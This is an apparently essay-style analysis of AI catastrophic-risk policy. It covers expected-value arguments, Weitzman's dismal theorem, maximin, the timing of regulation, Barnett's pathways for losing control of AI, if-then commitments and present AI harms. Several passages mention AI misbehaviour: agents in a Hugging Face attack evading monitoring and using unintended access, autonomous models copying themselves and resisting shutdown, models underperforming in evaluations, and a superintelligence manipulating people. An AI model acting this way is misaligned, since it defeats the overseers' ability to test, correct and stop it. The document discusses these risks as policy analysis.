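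Thorstad's last objection is that the number of future people may be far smaller than 10¹⁶. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and if they settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

In another paper by Thorstad, *High risk, low reward*, a simple model has a surprising implication for people who think the danger is high. If each century is worth *v* and has the same risk of extinction, *r*, the expected value of the future is

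$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If the risk per century, *r*, is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether *r* is high or low, because a tenth of a higher risk is a larger reduction, but the future it protects is shorter. A higher estimate of the risk therefore doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it.

The main way to avoid this result is to assume that humanity is in a short "time of perils" and that the risk will fall sharply if it survives. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human existence. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century. Thorstad finds little evidence that the danger will soon pass, but sets aside the argument most relevant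 to AI policy, that advanced AI would itself end the danger.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on an online forum, defends the longtermist case and mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. The expected number of future lives can be enormous even if a good outcome is unlikely. For example, a 1 percent chance of a safe future with Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives gives an expected 10¹⁴ lives. Thorstad's corrections would then greatly reduce the stakes and still leave them large, but the whole case would depend on the least certain part of the forecast.

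Thorstad's corrections don't affect the argument for saving people alive today, because Shulman and Thornley's main calculation gives no value to avoiding extinction beyond preventing the deaths themselves. A policymaker can accept all of the corrections and still approve a programme that cuts the risk by a few in a million.

### When the expected loss has no limit

The economist Martin Weitzman found a different reason to give extreme outcomes great weight. Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers disasters whose size nobody can bound from past experience. The result, known as the dismal theorem, concerns how much people should give up now to have a little more in a future that might be terrible. In a simple form, that amount is proportional to

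$$E[e^{-\eta y}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of future consumption divided by today's, *f*(*y*) is the probability density of *y*, and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. A large negative *y* means ruin. Each time *y* falls by one, consumption shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 and, if η is 2, an extra dollar becomes about 7.4 times as valuable.

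If *y* follows a bell curve, the probability of ruin eventually shrinks faster than the value of the extra dollar grows, and the integral is finite. But people have to estimate the curve's spread from limited data, and their uncertainty about it makes extreme outcomes more likely. In Weitzman's analysis, the tail becomes "fat", so the probability falls only as a power of *y*. If it falls with the fourth power, the probability density drops by about a third as *y* moves from −10 to −11, while the value of the dollar rises more than sevenfold. The integral is then infinite, and people should in theory give up almost everything to protect themselves.

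The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. The theorem needs both a fat tail and a harm that grows without limit, so any ceiling on the harm makes the expected loss finite. In the worked example, the ceiling is the combined value of all American lives, $4.8 quadrillion.

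A ceiling makes the calculation possible, but the result may depend heavily on where the economist sets it. In a later article, Weitzman (2011) stood by the basic ideas more than the technical details. One of those ideas applies well beyond climate change. An analyst who assumes that the harm from AI has a thin tail because past technologies did limited damage has in effect assumed that the worst outcomes hardly matter. But a fat tail doesn't show which policy would make those outcomes less likely.

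### Judging policies by their worst outcomes

Some people would avoid these probabilities altogether by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The rule appeals when experts' estimates differ as widely as they do for AI. But a person who followed it in every decision would refuse to cross a road for any reward, since the worst outcome of crossing is death.

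Maximin may also give no answer about AI. Without strict regulation, a company might build a system that kills everyone, but strict regulation might delay a tool that would have stopped a fatal pandemic. If extinction is possible either way, the worst outcomes are equally bad, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either policy, even if extinction is a thousand times more likely under one than the other.

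The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it suited only unusual choices, in which people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and risk intolerable outcomes if they choose anything else. A ban on one especially dangerous experiment might meet these conditions, but a general slowdown of AI probably wouldn't, because many people care strongly about the medical and economic gains they would lose.

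Environmental law has a related idea, the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version, in which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Almost anyone who judges risks by expected loss could agree with that. A stronger version would forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

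The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A drug regulator who demands more tests protects patients from bad drugs but lets others die while they wait for good ones. The same applies to an AI model that finds flaws in software. Releasing it might help attackers, and withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws their staff could have fixed. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks.

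Sunstein still accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. It lets governments take special care when they can't estimate the probabilities, as long as they consider what the precautions cost and what new dangers they create. This rule gives the worst case more weight than a calculation of expected loss would, but an official applying it to AI would need evidence that a proposed regulation would make the worst case less likely.

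### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Expected loss has the opposite problem from a rule that ignores probabilities, because it counts every chance, however small. Bostrom illustrated this in "Pascal's Mugging", where a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward. Suppose a stranger offers to save 10¹⁵ lives by magic for $100, and the listener puts the chance that this is true at one in a trillion. The expected benefit is 1,000 lives, so by this rule the listener should pay. If the listener is more sceptical, the stranger can promise to save enough lives to make up for it.

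Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it favours even a tiny chance of a gain over any certain good, as long as the gain is large enough. Some reject fanaticism by ignoring every probability below a cut-off. But a cut-off of two in a million would lead a government to reject 1,000 safety measures that each reduced the risk by one in a million, even though together they would reduce it by about one in 1,000. Others limit how much good any outcome can contain. Near the limit, saving more lives adds almost nothing, which is also hard to accept.

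People who worry about AI reply that the probabilities they have in mind aren't tiny. The median AI researcher put outcomes as bad as extinction at about 5 percent, which is too high to call a Pascalian worry, just as it would be for a house fire. Even the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Shulman and Thornley's estimates of existential risk from AI are close to Ord's 10 percent over a century.

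This reply is right about the danger, but a programme's effect on it can still be tiny. The worked example requires a cut of only 2.1 in a million. A small effect isn't a problem by itself. People sensibly wear seat belts on short drives, when the chance that the belt will save them is far below one in a million. But records of many thousands of crashes support that choice, while the mugger offers only a promise.

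AI safety measures fall between these cases, and some are much closer to the seat belt than others. A company can test whether a monitoring system catches agents that try to evade it, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that such attempts happen outside simulations. Such evidence gives officials a reason to expect some benefit that doesn't depend on how terrible extinction would be, though it can't establish that the system cuts the chance of extinction by two in a million rather than one.

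The charge of fanaticism is much stronger against longtermist arguments that rely on cutting the risk by a few in 100 trillion. No test could distinguish such a small benefit from an equally small harm. Counting only present lives avoids most of this problem, because the stakes are then limited and a small enough cut in the risk fails the cost-benefit test.

### From the size of a risk to the next dollar

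A danger can be enormous without being the best use of more money. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a catastrophe after a government has spent *x* dollars on preventing it, and let *V* be the dollar value of what would be lost. The next dollar is worth spending if

$$-P'(x) \times V > 1$$

where −*P*′(*x*) is the amount by which one more dollar lowers the probability. The remaining risk, *P*(*x*), doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose one danger has a 10 percent chance of killing every American and another $10 billion would reduce that chance by one in a million. A second danger has a 0.1 percent chance of doing the same, but $10 billion would reduce it by five in a million. The money would buy about $4.8 billion of safety against the larger danger and $24 billion against the smaller one.

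The first dollars spent on a danger usually achieve the most. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1 percent. Halving either chance lowers that risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point. They put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, based on an estimate for 2020, and concluded that governments still had many cheap opportunities to reduce risk. This argument supports more spending better than the size of the risk alone does, but it weakens as budgets grow, so a figure from 2020 is a poor guide to the value of another dollar in 2026.

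*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where Thorstad worked, likewise treats how AI could cause a catastrophe as a separate question from how tractable the problem is and how it compares with other causes.

The size of the risk matters more when a measure would remove a fixed share of it, as better monitoring might. Ignoring discounting, the $10 billion programme breaks even if it removes one part in 24,000 of a 5 percent chance of extinction, or about one part in 1,800 of a 0.38 percent chance. The share it has to remove is about 13 times as large at the lower estimate, but still less than a tenth of 1 percent.

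## Whether to act before the dangerous systems exist

A safety measure can be worthwhile and still be better delayed for a few years, until people know more about the danger. The fourth premise is that measures for advanced AI should not wait, because acting now can reduce the worst cases and it may be too late to do so later.

### Two dilemmas about timing

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that faces regulators of any new technology. While the technology is young, they could easily change its course, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Public-health doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, for example, but couldn't show that small amounts of lead harmed the public. When researchers could show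 this decades later, oil companies and carmakers already relied on lead. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could cheaply reverse, because he didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI improves from month to month, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and major laws usually take years. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks. Those who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, which, like the technology, can become hard to change.

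A government that waits three years to act could know little more than it does now, unless it makes AI companies disclose what they know about their models. The companies know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model performed in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves.

### When acting now beats waiting

Suppose a government can take a measure now or wait until the danger is clear. As a simple rule, it should act now if

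$$C < p \times q \times e \times L$$

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *q* is the chance that waiting closes the option, *e* is the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, and *L* is the loss.

The size of the worst case can't settle the timing by itself. At the US transport department's value per life, all American lives are worth $4.8 quadrillion. With that as *L*, and with *p* at 1 percent, *q* at 10 percent and *e* at 1 percent, the right-hand side is $48 billion, so the government should act now if the measure costs less than that. If *q* is only 1 percent, the limit falls to $4.8 billion. If *q* is zero, the government should wait however large *L* is, because it could take the same measure later with the same effect.

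The rule is slightly too strict, because a government that waits may still have to pay for the measure later. Allowing for that, the condition is

$$C\,[1 - p(1-q)] < p \times q \times e \times L$$

With the numbers above, the bracketed term is 0.991 and makes almost no difference. If *p* were 50 percent, it would be 0.55, and the government should be willing to pay nearly twice as much as the simple rule allows.

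Both versions assume that an early measure would work as well as a later one. If officials could write a better rule after learning more, even a free early rule beats waiting only if it is more than (1 − *q*) times as effective as the later one. When *q* is 10 percent, the early rule has to be more than 90 percent as effective. If the later rule would be twice as effective, *q* would have to be above 50 percent for the early rule to be the better choice.

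That test applies only when the government has to choose between the two rules. Some early measures just keep the later rule possible, so their value is the option value of lowering *q*. Suppose the later rule would prevent half the loss, and *p* is still 1 percent. A step today that cuts *q* from 10 to 9 percent is then worth up to $240 billion. Such a step is much easier to justify than strict rules now, although nobody can measure *q* any better than *p*.

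### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, published in August, Barnett (2026) looks for everything that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of advanced AI. In 2025, Barnett and Scher wrote that their research was mainly about a global halt, and that they were concentrating on preserving the option because a halt was not yet politically possible. Barnett therefore has more reason than most to look for arguments against waiting.

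The paper assumes that governments wanting to restrain AI would ban training runs above a compute threshold. They would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips as they left the factory. They would also restrict research that made small training runs more powerful, and let other countries check that they were complying. People could keep using existing models.

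Barnett's plan focuses on training because training is much easier to detect than use is. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments would therefore have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett's definition of such a model covers those that can cause the harm directly, those that can substantially help to build a directly harmful model, and those that someone could modify to do either.

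Barnett finds 15 pathways by which governments could lose the option and rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| What goes wrong | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production | Cheating on chip monitoring |
| The training threshold | Better algorithms; new methods, including running models for longer | Training spread across small clusters; failure of limits on research | |
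| Dangerous models | Development; public release; release of an autonomous model | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

Progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse because people can't unlearn it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model would take 100,000 of today's chips, 100 would be enough after about six years at the lower rate, or less than two at the higher rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the computing threshold for regulation and monitoring smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough, they could no longer control AI by controlling computing power.

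A dangerous model would be just as hard to take back. The leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training routinely leaves copies on many chips. Even if a company deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove that to a rival state. After a public release, thousands of people might have copies. An autonomous model might also copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and thinks even these might fail.

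The pathways also reinforce each other. Barnett thinks eight of the other 14 could lead directly to someone developing a dangerous model. Barnett adds that nobody can see the points of no return in advance, because researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many and can't tell what a model will be able to do until they train it. Barnett concludes that governments should act early.

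That conclusion doesn't follow from the uncertainty alone. A point of no return that nobody can see could be next year, but it could also be decades away or already past, and early measures would achieve little in the last two cases. Barnett's list also leaves out ways restraint could become easier. A frightening accident might persuade states to accept inspections, much as the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on their nuclear sites, a precedent Barnett mentions. A fair estimate of *q* would weigh such possibilities against the 15 pathways.

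On the other hand, the opportunity to act before dangerous systems exist may have partly passed since August. Barnett would let people keep running existing models on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. But METR's November assessment suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. If the next few generations prove directly harmful, today's models may already meet Barnett's definition, because they are helping to build those later models.

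### What early measures would cost

Barnett recommends that governments find out where AI chips are, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, track what AI can do, and start talks between the United States and China. None of this would stop AI development. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but gives no figures.

Some of these measures do look like small burdens, such as protecting whistleblowers, making developers report new capabilities and incidents, and funding research on chip monitoring. Others could be more burdensome. Barnett suggests that governments require chips to prove their location before they work, and limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips so that they rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. A university or start-up would then depend on a few large firms, some of which also develop AI. Export controls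 on chipmaking equipment would reduce its makers' sales and might encourage other countries to develop their own.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend something similar, though they think a treaty against frontier AI development is a bad idea. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now but build up their ability to regulate, with expert staff, secure testing, flexible legal powers and better information from companies. Building this ability takes years, so a government that began only once the danger was unmistakable would probably be too late. Supporters and opponents of a halt both want governments to know more about AI development, which is a good reason to think such measures are worthwhile whichever side is right.

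Winter and Bullock go too far when they say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on acting before dangerous AI systems exist. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of some benefit would justify this a thousand times over. But that also depends on the size of the benefit, and spending so much for a 5 percent chance of a negligible improvement could easily be a waste. Political capital is also much harder to replace than money.

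### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society slowly, want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2025 Knight Columbia essay recommends early-warning systems, help for defenders who want to use AI, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty, for example by funding research on how criminals actually use AI, about which little is known, and by requiring companies to report failures. These measures would make a government more likely to learn something useful while it waited.

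"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, its term for limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, these limits could do damage. Fewer companies would compete, and only their employees would have the access needed for much safety research. Many products would rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

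Narayanan and Kapoor admit that treating AI as a normal technology could also be a mistake. Wide access to powerful models would help society cope with a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They don't think compromise can remove this conflict. They advise governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view is right. They would also cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course.

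They returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions. By their definition, government action is more extraordinary the more it:

- restricts an activity because of harm that hasn't yet happened;
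- burdens people who wouldn't be directly responsible for that harm;
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They also concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker can use a new model without first reorganising a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor object on practical grounds that restrictions gain little time. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restricting the leading companies would delay attackers by months. To gain more time, a government would have to restrict open models, then access to paid services, and perhaps even researchers' movements between countries. Nuclear weapons controls could rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no similar physical bottleneck for AI.

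Barnett sees a chokepoint in chip production, because a small number of factories make almost all the most advanced AI chips. A shortage of chips can limit who trains a frontier model, but it does little to stop people running a model that someone has already released. Barnett accepts this, which is why the plan targets training. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is narrower than it looks, because they acknowledge that even a delay of a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to fix their software.

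They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order. This is a serious problem for their own proposal, because a resilience programme protects people only if it is carried out. A fair comparison would be between the restrictions a government could enforce and the defences it would actually build.

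Resilience also works better against misuse than against loss of control. Screening DNA orders can stop a human attacker at a known step, but a highly capable AI system might look for a step that nobody had guarded. The AI Futures Project compares this to the difference between ordinary computer security and espionage. Good passwords keep out most criminals but not a determined national spy agency, and spy agencies must also ensure that their own staff are loyal. By the same reasoning, the group wants developers to ensure that a powerful AI does not have the goal of harming people.

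Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a badly behaved system would fail in less important jobs before anyone trusted it with consequential ones. The attack on Hugging Face in July is some evidence against this, because the agents used access that nobody had meant to give them.

### Whether "speculative" risks can wait

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI with the wrong goals does enormous harm, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further observations resolved the uncertainty. They argue that the chance of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

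The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction is sound. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war by 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. Unknown facts about leaders' intentions could settle that question too. The group adds that Narayanan and Kapoor treat the erosion of social trust as an important risk, even though nobody has a precise model of how AI might cause it.

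The group also recalls early March 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The group accepts that one case of worriers being right doesn't show that they usually are, but it argues that someone who is very unsure whether a thing is safe shouldn't act as if they were sure.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't explicitly tell governments to ignore speculative risks, and they support research on them. Astronomers lost little by waiting for more research on the asteroid, because they could expect to know its path years before its possible impact in 2032. But nobody can promise that research will settle whether advanced AI is controllable before someone builds a system that isn't. Governments have reason to wait for research only if it will resolve the uncertainty while they can still act on the answer.

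### Whether governments can undo a mistaken rule

The calculation so far leaves out the possibility that a government acts early, turns out to be wrong and can't change course. In November, Katja Grace (2026) wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of overregulation are "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation. Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, also thinks that if people stopped developing AI, they would be unlikely to go an extremely long time without restarting. She compares the opposite view to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again.

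Winter and Bullock think rules are harder to change than people expect. They cite nuclear power as an example. They believe overregulation kept out a clean source of energy and that the resulting air pollution probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also doubt that slower progress always makes the world safer, because authoritarian states might continue their research and powerful AI could help prevent a war or a pandemic.

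Other history is more encouraging about whether restrictions can be undone. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. AI companies would also have plenty of money to lobby against a rule they disliked.

To include this risk in the simple rule, let *s* be the chance that an unnecessary rule stays in force and *B* the benefits it would then prevent. The government should act now if

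$$C + (1-p) \times s \times B < p \times q \times e \times L$$

If a halt would prevent half the loss, with *p* at 1 percent and *q* at 10 percent, the right-hand side is $2.4 trillion. If an unnecessary halt would cost Americans $1 trillion a year for ten years, *B* is $10 trillion. A 20 percent chance of that adds about $2 trillion to the cost, so the halt passes only if its direct cost is below about $400 billion. A 50 percent chance adds about $5 trillion, and the halt fails. But if *p*, the chance that the danger is real, is 5 percent, the right-hand side is $12 trillion, and the halt could pass in either case.

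Grace's claim about the stakes therefore depends on either a fairly high estimate of the danger or a great deal of weight on future generations. Her claim that a halt wouldn't last for an extremely long time is more plausible, but Winter and Bullock could accept it and still object, because an unnecessary rule that lasted 20 years would do a lot of harm. Legislators could reduce that risk by giving the law an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to justify it again.

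### Rules that wait for a trigger

If-then commitments are meant to avoid acting either too early or too late. A developer or government decides in advance what precautions it will take if an AI system shows a particular dangerous ability. For example, a developer might commit to stronger security and closer monitoring of users if its model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Preparation takes some resources now, but the expensive measures begin only if the danger appears.

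In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, many of which include commitments to act if a model reaches a specified level of risk. Bengio and colleagues describe commitments by OpenAI to halt further development at its highest risk level until it has adequate safeguards, and by Meta to withhold a model at one risk level and stop developing it at the next. Such commitments prompted several companies to add extra safeguards to new models that year.

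The commitments work only if tests detect the danger, and models can perform worse in an evaluation than elsewhere. Tests also miss problems that depend on how people use a model. In one study, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which raised their rate of errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, by 10 to 30 percentage points. The models' benchmark scores hardly changed, so a trigger based on those scores wouldn't have gone off.

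Even when there is evidence of danger, the company usually decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and a company that pauses may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. According to METR, Anthropic may have crossed its early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration nearly four months before announcing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in less time than that.

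A trigger also has to allow time for the response. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, and that this time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. A company that needs two months to strengthen its safeguards could wait until AI reaches about 680 hours. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law would have to start at about ten hours, and the best public models already reach up to 27. Governments could shorten the delay by passing a law now that takes effect only when the trigger is reached, but they would have to write it with today's limited knowledge.

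If Barnett is right that nobody can reliably take back a dangerous model, most existing triggers come too late, because developers test for dangerous abilities only after the model exists. A trigger meant to prevent such a model from existing would have to use evidence available before training, such as planned computing power or the abilities of earlier models. That evidence is less reliable, so governments would have to accept more false alarms.

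## The case for putting current systems first

Someone can accept that advanced AI might kill millions of people and still think regulators should start with the AI systems already in use. The argument for starting there is based on what people know about present harm, who suffers it, and whether officials can tell if a remedy works. Many of its supporters also suspect that warnings about future systems help the companies that issue them.

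### Harm that has already happened

In a 2023 Noema essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that the first concern should be suffering that AI is already known to be able to cause. For example, governments can use facial recognition to track citizens, and anyone can fake a video of an event that never happened. Richards and colleagues consider it impractical to plan around distant forecasts, because the unknowns multiply as forecasters look further ahead. They would still fund some research on the risk of extinction but object to making that risk a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

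Present harm also has identifiable victims. A court can order a government to repay the people who received false debt notices under Robodebt or the families caught up in the Dutch benefits scandal. Nobody can name the people a future system might kill, but that doesn't make their deaths matter less, just as a bridge inspection matters even though the engineer doesn't know who would be on the bridge if it fell.

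A harm with a 1 percent chance of happening has a greater expected loss than a certain harm if it is more than 100 times as large. People can also be certain that a harm exists without knowing how to reduce it. For example, criminals clearly use AI for fraud, but a particular law against it may achieve nothing.

The philosopher Huw Price, who co-wrote *Nature and the Machines*, replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that someone who wants to set aside a risk of extinction has to be much surer than someone who wants to investigate it. He compares the debate to a criminal trial, where the prosecution carries the heavier burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. As a crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights.

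This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't enough to show that the danger should come first. Richards and colleagues compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend relatively little because it is so unlikely. Yet Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early efforts to detect asteroids saved lives very cheaply, so a danger can be worth some spending without being a top priority.

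Richards and colleagues also expect plenty of warning, because before a rogue AI could do without people, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, answer that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets or manipulate people into helping it, so these checkpoints might not stop it. Nor would they stop a person who uses AI to make a pathogen, since that doesn't require an automated economy.

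### What incident counts measure

The most widely cited figures on present harm come from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Qiao and colleagues report that it recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from about 380 in 2025 to about 575 in 2026.

These counts don't measure how often AI causes harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the database draws on news reports, which language models sort into categories. The database also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't yet. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and then began reclassifying older entries, so some of the rise from 2024 to 2025 may come from the change. More news about AI also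 means more stories to count, and the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Entries from two days in November 2026 differ greatly in seriousness, though each counts as one. One concerns a British man who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Others cover a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, and a law professor who lost a year's lecture notes to an AI assistant but later recovered them.

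A single incident can also harm a huge number of people. In December 2025, an update to xAI's chatbot Grok let users alter pictures of real women and minors. TIME cites an estimate that Grok was afterwards producing 6,700 sexualised images per hour, which would be about 160,000 a day if that rate held.

The database also misses a great deal because many incidents never become public, as the OECD's *AI Incidents* page points out. People usually notice when a fraudster empties their bank account, but those denied a loan by a biased program may never find out why. According to TIME, reports of AI discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. This may partly reflect which harms are easiest to notice. A regulator could use such data to spot a new kind of fraud, but ranking harms by the number of entries would neglect the ones that victims can't see.

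### Who bears the harm

Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously but object to comparing everything by expected value. Analysts using formal methods can easily multiply a small probability by trillions of future lives, but they have no good way to quantify dignity or justice, so they end up giving these less weight. On a rights-based view, benefits to others can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

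The AI Now Institute, a research group that began at New York University, has concentrated on the power that AI gives to governments and companies. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites the institute's 2019 finding that the spread of facial recognition had barely slowed despite public concern. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe how Amazon's Ring doorbell business partnered with more than 2,000 US police departments and advised them on persuading reluctant residents to share their footage. People who walk past these doorbells have no say in whether they are recorded or whether the footage is shared.

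One way to include justice in a calculation is to give more weight to harm to people who are badly off. In the earlier example, a $10 billion programme broke even by cutting the chance of extinction by 2.1 in a million or by preventing about 700 deaths from current AI. If deaths among the poorest tenth of Americans counted five times as much as other deaths, a programme that protects only that group would match the same cut in extinction risk by preventing about 200 deaths. This weighting makes a real but limited difference, because extinction would kill the poor as well.

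The rights-based version is stronger when the government is doing the harm. Officials who are taking money from people unlawfully should stop, without weighing that duty against the value of AI safety research. But the rights argument doesn't give priority to every problem with current AI. A company that replaces its translators with software may hurt them badly without violating any right. People also have a right not to be killed, so a company that builds a dangerous system without the public's consent might violate rights on a vast scale.

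Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method. This may be true of calculations that include trillions of future people, but not of Shulman and Thornley's argument, which is based mainly on the deaths of people alive today.

### Whether officials can learn from their mistakes

A regulator of current systems can try a remedy, see what happens and correct it. AlgorithmWatch studied safeguards meant to stop chatbots from spreading election misinformation in Germany and Switzerland, and found that they often failed to recognise regional candidates. A company can fix that and run the test again. Richards and colleagues similarly argue that people already train staff and write software to combat phishing, but that a regulator can't work out what to do from speculation about how a superintelligence might manipulate someone.

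Measurement can also reveal harm from a system that appears to help. Qiao and colleagues cite an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, in which an AI tutor that could give direct answers improved results in practice sessions. After researchers took the tutor away, the students who had used it scored about 17 percent lower in examinations than students who hadn't used AI.

The best practical argument for starting with current systems is probably that even a bad first rule can teach officials something. However, most governments aren't yet set up to learn this way. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

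Feedback can also give false comfort about rare disasters. Price describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when NASA launched in cold weather despite engineers' warnings about the seals in its booster rockets. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles had already flown 24 times without such a disaster. Even if the engineers were right, 24 safe flights had a 79 percent chance of happening, so they were hardly any evidence for the managers' figure.

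NASA could investigate the accident and redesign the seals, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that if a superintelligence does pose an existential risk, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Officials who worked only on problems with quick feedback might get better at fixing chatbots, but they would never prepare for such a danger.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, sees talk of existential risk as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. Müller and Spielkamp explain why the subject might suit a company. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if AI kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore worry publicly about extinction at little expense, while compensating people for a discriminatory product would cost it money this year.

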